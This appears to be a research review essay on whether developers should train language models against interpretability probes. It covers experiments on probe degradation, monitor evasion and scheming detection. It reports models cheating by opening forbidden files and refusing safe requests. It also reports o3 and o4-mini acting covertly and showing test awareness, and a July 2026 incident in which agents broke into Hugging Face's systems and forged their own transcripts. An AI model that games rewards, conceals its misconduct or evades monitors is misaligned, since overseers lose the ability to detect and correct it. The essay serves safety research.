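The team then tested whether probes could still recognise the forbidden action. The table gives their balanced accuracy after 150 updates. The original probe started at 0.98.

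| Training | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the probe's score | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| The other methods | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

Passing the gradient through the probe therefore made the original probe almost useless, though it did not make the cheating harder to suppress. The probe lost some accuracy even without that gradient. Wong and colleagues had also found that a probe penalty can change activations when no gradient passes through the probe, but the models in their coding environment kept cheating.

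The outcomes may have differed partly because Countdown offered an easy honest alternative. The target was always the lowest number in the interval, and a model that learned this could earn the full reward without opening the file. It is harder to stop cheating with a penalty when cheating is the only easy way to succeed.

The trained models hardly ever cheated, so the team tested readability by running the original model's attempts through them and reading the resulting activations. This tests whether a trained model's activations represent the forbidden action when it processes another model's text. It is weaker evidence about whether a probe would catch the trained model if it found a new way to cheat.

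The effects of the penalty carried over to chess, which no model had trained on. In puzzles where the best move was stored in a file the model was forbidden to open, the original model opened the file in 30% of attempts. The model given ordinary training on Countdown opened it in 99%, and each model trained with a penalty opened it in at most 0.4%.

### Harmful answers

In a second set of experiments, Fel and colleagues used the probe as the only source of reward. They used the same Mistral and Llama models as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which sent gradients through harmfulness probes. They compared that method with a reward from a frozen reader, as in RLFR, scored along a difference-of-means direction.

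The table shows the average harmfulness (from 0 to 1) of answers to harmful requests, and the share of safe but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered. The team did not use these safe requests to choose checkpoints.

| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.70 | 91% | 0.87 |
| | Gradient through an updated probe | 0.16 | 91% | 0.64 |
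| | Reward from a frozen reader | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama without refusals | None | 0.71 | 89% | 0.87 |
| | Gradient through an updated probe | 0.19 | 86% | 0.52 |
| | Reward from a frozen reader | 0.01 | 81% | 0.85 |

The frozen reader produced the less harmful models and kept the original probe working, but the models also refused more safe requests. For Mistral, the share of safe requests answered fell by 24 percentage points, which would be a serious problem in a product. The team ran each setting only once.

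Two further comparisons suggest that the gradient made the original probe perform worse. In the first, the same probe supplied a reward but no gradient passed through it, and its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. The second started with a training method that used only a frozen reader and added a gradient through a fixed probe on the current model's activations. The original probe's AUROC then fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama.

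The original probe can still work after the concept's direction moves. With the frozen reader, the difference-of-means direction in Mistral turned by about 50°, and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. A probe only needs the classes to differ along its own weights. In the earlier example of lies and honest responses, the probe with weights (1, −1) works because lies score higher by 2. If the average difference between the classes turned from (3, 1) to (2, 0), lies would still score higher by 2.

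After longer training with the gradient, 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. Although the training had used layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, so moving the probe to another layer would not have solved the problem. Refitted linear probes still reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without any penalty for harm. The concept's representation had moved, but there was little sign of the nonlinear code seen in the artificial network.

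### Ensembles of toxicity probes

A developer could try to avoid these problems by training against several probes and keeping others in reserve. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, using Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They fitted each probe on 500 of the model's replies to toxic internet comments, labeled by a separate toxicity classifier. Probes fitted on different replies had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, so they read quite different directions.

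They used the probes in two ways. In preference learning, the model wrote five replies to each comment. They used the reply with the lowest probe score as the preferred answer and the one with the highest score as the rejected answer, and no gradient passed through the probe. In fine-tuning, the model learned to predict toxic comments. They added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss and passed the gradient through the frozen probe. This second method was meant for developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered text without imitating its tone.

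Before training, 22–23% of replies were toxic. The table shows the share after training, along with the AUROCs for the probes used in training, the held-out probes, and the refitted probes.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
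| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning without a probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning against one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning against ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Ten probes were no better than one at reducing toxicity. They seemed to help keep the concept readable in preference learning, but Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if the developer can refit a probe after training.

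Surprisingly, toxicity was hardest to read after the training that used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference learning from probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish the two answers. I doubt this, because in both cases the model learns only which of two texts is better and never receives a probe score. Chance may explain much of the difference, since each setting had only one run and Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy. After training with the text classifier, the refitted probes also did worse than the older held-out ones, perhaps because there were too few toxic replies to fit them on.

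The toxicity rates come from 100 replies, so the fine-tuning penalty prevented about three toxic ones. Making the penalty up to a thousand times stronger did not reliably reduce toxicity further. The original probes may have kept working after fine-tuning partly because the penalty had so little effect on the model.

### Frozen and updated probes

These studies seem to disagree about whether a developer should keep updating the probe. Libon and colleagues found that frozen probes failed and updated ones worked. Fel and colleagues got their best results by freezing part of their setup, and their artificial network developed a hidden code when they updated too often. The studies differed in what was frozen, what the gradient could change, and what the researchers measured, and these differences explain most of the conflict.

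| Method | What stays fixed | What the gradient can change directly | Harmfulness | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe on the current model | The probe's weights | The activations that the probe reads | Stays high | Degrades | Works |
| Updated probe on the current model | Neither the probe nor the model | The activations that the probe reads | Falls | Degrades | Works |
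| Frozen reader | The model that supplies the activations | Only which texts the model writes | Falls furthest | Mostly works | Works |

"Frozen" therefore describes different things. Updating a probe helps when it reads the changing model, but an update has nothing to correct when the reader is frozen.

The two teams' results on behaviour agree where they ran the same comparison. When Fel and colleagues sent gradients through a fixed probe, harmfulness stopped falling at 0.53 to 0.62. With an updated probe, it reached 0.05 to 0.07 after 50 updates, but the models then answered only 36–52% of safe requests. The figures of 0.16 and 0.19 in the earlier table are higher because the team accepted only checkpoints that answered at least 80% of the safe requests used for selection.

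The two papers also agree about readability, although their headline claims appear to conflict. Libon and colleagues say that monitorability survives because freshly fitted probes work (level 2), while Fel and colleagues report that the original probe fails (level 1). In Fel and colleagues' runs, the original probe's score fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the training probe was updated, but refitted probes reached 0.84 to 0.86. Libon and colleagues likewise found that fresh probes worked after training against frozen probes, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. Updating the probe during training improved the model's behaviour, but it did not keep the original probe working, and new probes worked without it.

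Libon and colleagues explain the failure as a shift of all activations across the frozen probe's boundary. A pure shift changes every score by the same amount, so it would make a fixed threshold useless but leave the AUROC unchanged. Fel and colleagues saw the AUROC fall as well, so harmful and harmless answers must also have moved relative to each other in their runs. A developer could fix a pure shift by choosing a new threshold, but would need to refit the probe if the answers had also moved relative to each other.

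Updating the probe frequently may still lead the model to encode a concept nonlinearly. In the harmfulness experiments, Fel and colleagues detected no nonlinear code when they updated the probe after every step. But those runs were short and used small models, and the team considers it an open question whether its mostly favourable results hold for the largest models and longest training runs.

### Useless answers that a probe accepts

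A working probe does not guarantee a useful model. Fel and colleagues continued training with the frozen reader for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. The training succeeded by two measures, since the original probe still had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86 and harmfulness was still 0.01.

The models' answers had become useless. When asked to write a defamatory article about a US president, Mistral replied that it was not a lawyer, condemned illegal activities and urged everyone to do what was right. Llama produced a string of half-finished phrases about ethics and legal advice. Answers to harmful requests had grown to the 256-token limit, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests.

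The long runs with gradients through the probe were even worse. They produced broken text, such as a single repeated letter, and the original probe also stopped working.

Fel and colleagues suggest limiting the length of answers or how far the model may drift from its starting point. The experiment also shows why a developer should measure over-refusal separately. A model that never answers has a harmfulness score of zero and gives a harmfulness probe nothing to detect.

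## Whether internal signals should be kept out of training

A developer who trains on an internal signal may get a better-behaved model but lose a way of checking it. Some researchers conclude that developers should use internal signals only to test models, not to train them. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". His rule allows a developer to train on a model's final output, but never on how the model reached it or on any technique for analysing that process. This rules out training on written reasoning as well as on activations.

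The debate intensified in February 2026 over Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay that proposes guiding training with interpretability tools. Satya Benson objected on LessWrong that optimisation pressure would degrade the tools. Other critics feared that Goodfire would sell such methods to the companies that train the most capable models. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda doesn't know whether using internals to train frontier models would be good for safety overall, but thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out.

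The argument for a held-out test has four premises:

1. Developers need a check on alignment that is independent of training.
2. Training on a signal makes the signal less reliable.
3. The damage spreads to other ways of reading the model's internals.
4. Those readings reveal enough to be worth protecting.

All four have to hold. If training on a probe damaged only that probe, for example, a developer could train on one probe and test with another.

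### The need for an independent check

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses scheming, where a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims, to explain the need for signals kept out of training. If the signs of scheming disappear during training, the model may have stopped scheming or may have learned to hide it better, and its outward behavior looks the same in either case.

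OpenAI and Apollo Research faced this problem when they trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of principles against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models' written reasoning showed more awareness of being tested. When the researchers removed this awareness from the reasoning, covert actions became more common, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

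A detector that was not used in training can help distinguish a model that has stopped scheming from one that is hiding it. Suppose we consider the two equally likely, and the detector passes 95% of honest models and 20% of scheming ones. If this model passes, the probability that it is scheming falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.95), or about 17%. If the developer had instead trained the model until it passed, it would pass whether or not it was scheming, so the result would not be evidence either way. The training might still have made the model more honest, but we would need other evidence of that.

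Nanda doesn't dispute that developers need to audit models, but argues that a ban also has a downside, because internals may make it easier to specify what we want. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. If activations reveal the difference, a developer could train on it directly.

### Every training signal is a proxy

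The second premise is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, an Alignment Forum post, compares the process to natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviours that the tools catch, and further training for capability creates new ones. After many rounds, the surviving bad behaviours are the ones that the tools miss.

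Nanda replies that this is true of training in general, because a developer always picks some proxy for good behaviour and optimises it. By convention, developers may do this with a model's outputs but not with its written reasoning, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to forbid it for internals while allowing it for outputs. A commenter on the post added that the reward models used in preference learning often end in a linear layer, so they are much like a probe on the final residual stream. Developers have trained against such reward models for years, apparently without ruining interpretability.

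Another commenter answered that the objection is to losing the last detector, not to using proxies. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and one who has trained on both can still check the activations. If the developer trains on the activations too and the bad behaviour disappears, there is nothing left to check. This may be a reason to treat internals differently even if they are no more fragile than any other signal. But the argument treats all internals as one signal, which is the subject of the third premise.

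How the signal enters training also matters. One commenter guessed that reinforcement learning on a probe's score would do more damage than sending gradients through the probe, because the model would learn to evade many probes instead of exploiting the weaknesses of one. Later reward-hacking experiments by Fel and colleagues suggest the opposite, since the original probe became almost useless only when gradients passed through it. But these were short runs on a small model, so the guess could still be right for larger models.

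### Whether the damage spreads

Nanda says, "Interpretability is not a single technique that breaks or not." If linear probes stop working, nonlinear ones may still work, and activation oracles may work even if all probes fail. Training against a probe for one concept may leave other concepts readable. Nobody can settle this by argument, and Nanda worries that the field will ban a promising line of research because of untested assumptions.

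The risk may also depend on the purpose of the training. Nanda speculates that training on internals to improve a skill, such as writing code without needless error handling, would do little harm to audits. Training against reward hacking seems riskier, because it might damage the detection of deception in general. The training targets most useful for safety may therefore be the ones where evasion would do the most harm.

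Nanda is more worried about methods that regularly retrain the probe, for instance every 100 steps. Training against a frozen probe teaches the model to avoid one decision boundary, and a developer can probably fit another probe afterwards. If the probe is retrained to keep detecting the concept, training pushes the model to make the concept unreadable to any such probe. Nanda concedes that retraining would probably make the method work better, as Libon and colleagues found.

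A commenter challenged this reasoning, arguing that if training has so far only moved the concept to where a refitted probe can still detect it, there is no reason to expect something worse next time. On this view, a developer who was willing to take the risk once should be willing to refit the probe and take it again.

But even a constant risk per refit adds up. If each refit had an independent 2% chance of making the concept unreadable, a run of 5,000 steps with a refit every 100 steps would have a 64% chance of doing so. The risk per refit may be far smaller than 2%, or may depend on which nonlinear codes the network can use. Fel and colleagues saw a hidden code form under frequent updates in an artificial network but not in their harmfulness experiments, so the evidence supports Nanda's worry but doesn't show how often the problem would occur in practice.

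Goodfire gives another reason to expect some spread. Its essay notes that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If training made that assumption false, several separately built tools could fail together. Goodfire is therefore more optimistic about tools that can read more complicated representations, such as activation oracles.

### Whether internals are worth protecting

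Nanda also questions how much would be lost by training on internal signals. In early 2026, Nanda did not trust any existing lie detector and regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its audits as experimental, with no important decision depending on it. Nanda thought that model internals had not yet proved important, except in probes for detecting misuse.

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence on both sides. OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and their 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". The agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that about 7% of the transcripts it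 checked contained successful small-scale forgeries, and could not rule out better ones it missed. An agent can forge a transcript without changing the activations that produced it, so a record of those activations would have been a useful check.

However, OpenAI said that its monitor for written reasoning, which was not running on those agents, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In that case, OpenAI needed to use the monitor it already had rather than a better one. Henry also cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which thinks most existing techniques struggle with long chains of thought and with agents in complex environments, conditions that fit this incident well.

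The case for protecting internals has become stronger since Nanda wrote the post. OpenAI now uses activation probes as the first layer of its monitoring, and Anthropic has used descriptions of activations to trace a model's fault to its training data. Written reasoning has also become less reliable. According to a statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI expects that if future generations show similar declines, it will soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misalignment. It is therefore looking into alternatives, including methods based on activations.

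Still, the CHIVE experiments found that current tools often add little to a careful reading of the transcript. So the strongest reason to protect internals is that they may become much more useful. This reason is weaker than it seems, because training one model against a probe doesn't damage the next model, which a developer can train without the probe. The habit of training against probes could last, though, especially if models trained this way perform better and competitors do it too.

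### Adoption before evidence

The critics also doubt that developers would wait for the research that Nanda wants. According to one commenter, companies assume that a useful method causes no obfuscation unless someone has already shown that it does. The commenter's first example was that Anthropic originally trained on its models' written reasoning. The second was that OpenAI published evidence that such training leads to obfuscation, but then used deliberative alignment, the method from its scheming experiment, without measuring whether it also leads to obfuscation.

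OpenAI's study of deliberative alignment used the model's written reasoning to check the result. OpenAI says this works only if the model can express its thinking without optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. But deliberative alignment teaches the model to reason about the company's principles. That differs from penalising bad thoughts and may do no damage, but it means the study's check was not fully independent of its training.

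Nanda thinks researchers outside a company could easily test whether a method causes obfuscation, and would make this a priority. But showing obfuscation might not be enough to stop developers from using the method. They would also want evidence that it fails at its purpose or breaks a tool they need. Researchers could show that developers need written reasoning, because anyone can read it and see that it is useful. Showing the same for a probe would be harder if its value was still uncertain.

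Nanda also expected engineering problems to delay adoption, since the systems that train frontier models are highly optimised and expensive to interrupt. A commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take at most a few days and carry little risk of breaking anything else. Nanda conceded that this use would be only fairly annoying, because a developer could run the finished texts through the model again. Engineering difficulty therefore does little to keep probes out of training.

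Nanda doubted that selling such methods to frontier developers would be profitable for Goodfire, because there are only about five possible customers and each could probably reproduce the work for less than $25 million. If that is right, Goodfire is less likely to supply the method, but a developer who wanted it could build it without a supplier.

### Intentional design

Goodfire's proposal, intentional design, is more ambitious than adding a probe to the reward. A model normally learns everything that training on a text rewards. For instance, training on sums worked out in pirate speech makes the model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. Intentional design aims to let the developer keep the improvement in arithmetic and reject the pirate speech.

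To do this, the developer first has to find out what a model would learn from a text. Goodfire illustrates this with a sparse autoencoder, multiplying each feature's activation at a token by the gradient along the feature's vector, as in Gradient × Input, and averaging over the text. Suppose the vector for arithmetic is (1, 0) and the vector for pirate speech is (0, 1), and that training would push one token's activation by (0.4, 0.1) and another's by (0.2, 0.5).

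| Feature | First token: activation × push | Second token: activation × push | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pirate speech | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.4 |

This text would strengthen both features equally. A user could then ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and the training program would reject the changes labeled as pirate talk. Goodfire also imagines a language model that reads a written constitution, examines what each example would teach, and decides what the model being trained should learn from it.

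Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns another way to express the concept. Goodfire's principle is therefore to give the model an acceptable way to fit the data, rather than block what it would otherwise learn from the data. The company cites preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning among its inspirations.

This might work, according to Nanda, because gradient descent takes the path of least resistance. Suppose a model can fit harmful medical data either by learning a narrow habit, at a difficulty of 5, or by becoming harmful in general, at a difficulty of 3. Ordinary training will make it harmful in general. If an obstacle raises the difficulty of general harmfulness only to 4, that is still the easier route, and the model will learn to get around the obstacle. If the obstacle raises it to 6, the model will learn the narrow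 habit instead. The obstacle can therefore be imperfect, as long as it makes general harmfulness harder to learn than the narrow habit. If the data leave no acceptable alternative, the obstacle has to block every way around it that training could find.

One critic replied to Benson that choosing among the parts of a gradient would help only if the developer could identify and correctly interpret all of them. Otherwise, the critic argued, the training pressure would shift to the parts that nobody understands. Goodfire's tools are incomplete. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, co-founder Tom McGrath described a shift from sparse autoencoders to methods for studying the more intricate geometric structures that concepts occupy. According to the company's essay, the meaning of a model's components can also drift during training, so a label that was correct at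 the start may later be wrong.

In the example, an uninterpreted part of the model makes evasion easier. If it reduced the added difficulty from 3 to 1, the model would still become harmful in general. But the critic goes too far in requiring complete understanding, because an added difficulty of 2.5 would still be enough to prevent this. The objection is most serious when cheating earns more than honest work, as it did in the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, because training then keeps rewarding ways around the obstacle.

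Goodfire cites its work on hallucinations as evidence that the principle can succeed. It reports that a reward from a probe on a frozen copy of the model remained effective over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging, but the reward came from scoring finished texts, so the result doesn't show that a developer can choose what a model learns from a gradient. According to the essay, current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

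Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, so that the test remains an independent check. Tools for training must use little compute because they run at every step, so sparse autoencoders would suit training. Tests before release can use much more compute, so they could include activation oracles and AI agents that investigate the model at length. Goodfire describes every such solution as hypothetical and says developers would have to test it extensively before using it near a frontier training run.

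### Monitors that reward evasion by accident

A developer can teach a model to evade a monitor without ever training on the monitor's score. Suppose a model in reinforcement learning earns a reward of 1 for completing a task, and a monitor stops any run it recognises as cheating, so that the run earns nothing. If the monitor catches 90% of familiar cheats and 20% of unfamiliar ones, a familiar cheat has an expected reward of 0.1 and an unfamiliar one 0.8. Training will therefore favour the unfamiliar cheats. Giving stopped runs full credit would remove this incentive, but it would also reward the cheating.

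OpenAI addressed this kind of problem in October 2026, when it described how it monitors its internal agents. It treated "monitoring agents without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion" as a separate subject from the accuracy of the monitors. This aim does not ban any particular method. A developer could pursue it by keeping monitor scores out of training altogether, or by using the alarms only to find and repair the environments that encourage cheating.

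The aim is in line with OpenAI's 2025 recommendation that frontier developers avoid training practices that erode their ability to monitor written reasoning. The same caution would make sense for activation probes, since a run they miss never reaches the later layers of OpenAI's cascade.

### Four practical positions

The debate leaves developers with at least four policies to choose from:

| Policy | Main advantage | Main weakness | Evidence that would favour it |
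|---|---|---|---|
| No use in training | Keeps every reader as an independent check | Gives up a way to specify good behaviour | Training against one reader also blinds very different ones |
| Use with some readers held back | Allows training and testing | Different readers may fail together | Held-back readers still find known flaws after long training |
| Use only without gradients through the probe | Puts less direct pressure on the activations | The model can learn texts that fool the probe | Probes keep working in large models, and independent tests show better behaviour |
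| Research use only | Produces evidence without risking released models | Others may adopt the results too early | Effects change with scale, or developers adopt methods without testing them |

A ban on using internal signals in training is hard to follow because a probe can affect which model survives even if its score never enters training. Suppose every training run produces a scheming model, and a probe has a 20% chance of missing each one. A developer who discards flagged models and trains again has an 89% chance of getting an unflagged one within ten attempts, if the errors are independent. To keep the test independent, the developer would have to limit the number of attempts or do the final check with a probe that played no part in the earlier choices. The ban is most attractive if held-out probes catch misalignment that behavioural tests and checks of the model's written reasoning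 miss, because otherwise the developer gives up a training method to protect a test of little value.

The second policy requires readers that fail for different reasons, so two probes fitted on the same examples are a poor choice, even if their weights differ. A better experiment would start with many models that have known hidden flaws, train half of them against a probe, and then give the models to auditors who use other tools and don't know which models were trained this way. If the auditors found 80% of the flaws in the untrained half and 78% in the trained half, the damage would appear to be small. If they found only 30% in the trained half, that would support a ban. The auditors should examine only models that still have their flaw after training, since failing to find a flaw that is no longer there is not a missed detection.

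*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* suggests keeping a version of the model that has not been trained on interpretability, instead of keeping an interpretability tool out of training. The developer would run its evaluations on this old version, trust the new, trained version no more than the old one, and make both equally available so that outsiders could compare them. But later training can introduce flaws that the old version lacks, so a clean result on the old version cannot show that the new one is safe.

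Using a probe in training without passing gradients through it has the best direct support so far, especially when a frozen reader supplies the activations. The original probe mostly kept working in these experiments, although long training could still produce useless answers. Nanda is also less concerned about this use than about using gradients, but accepts that it could still break the probe. The strongest further support would be the same result on a frontier-scale model, with a difficult task that rewards cheating and with tests of behaviour that don't depend on the probe. A developer could combine this policy with held-back readers with little extra effort.

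Nanda comes closest to defending research use only, since the post does not recommend training frontier models in this way. Critics worry that if an experiment succeeds, the method will be used outside research. Developers could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance which held-out tests a method must pass, and at what model size, before anyone uses it on a model meant for release.
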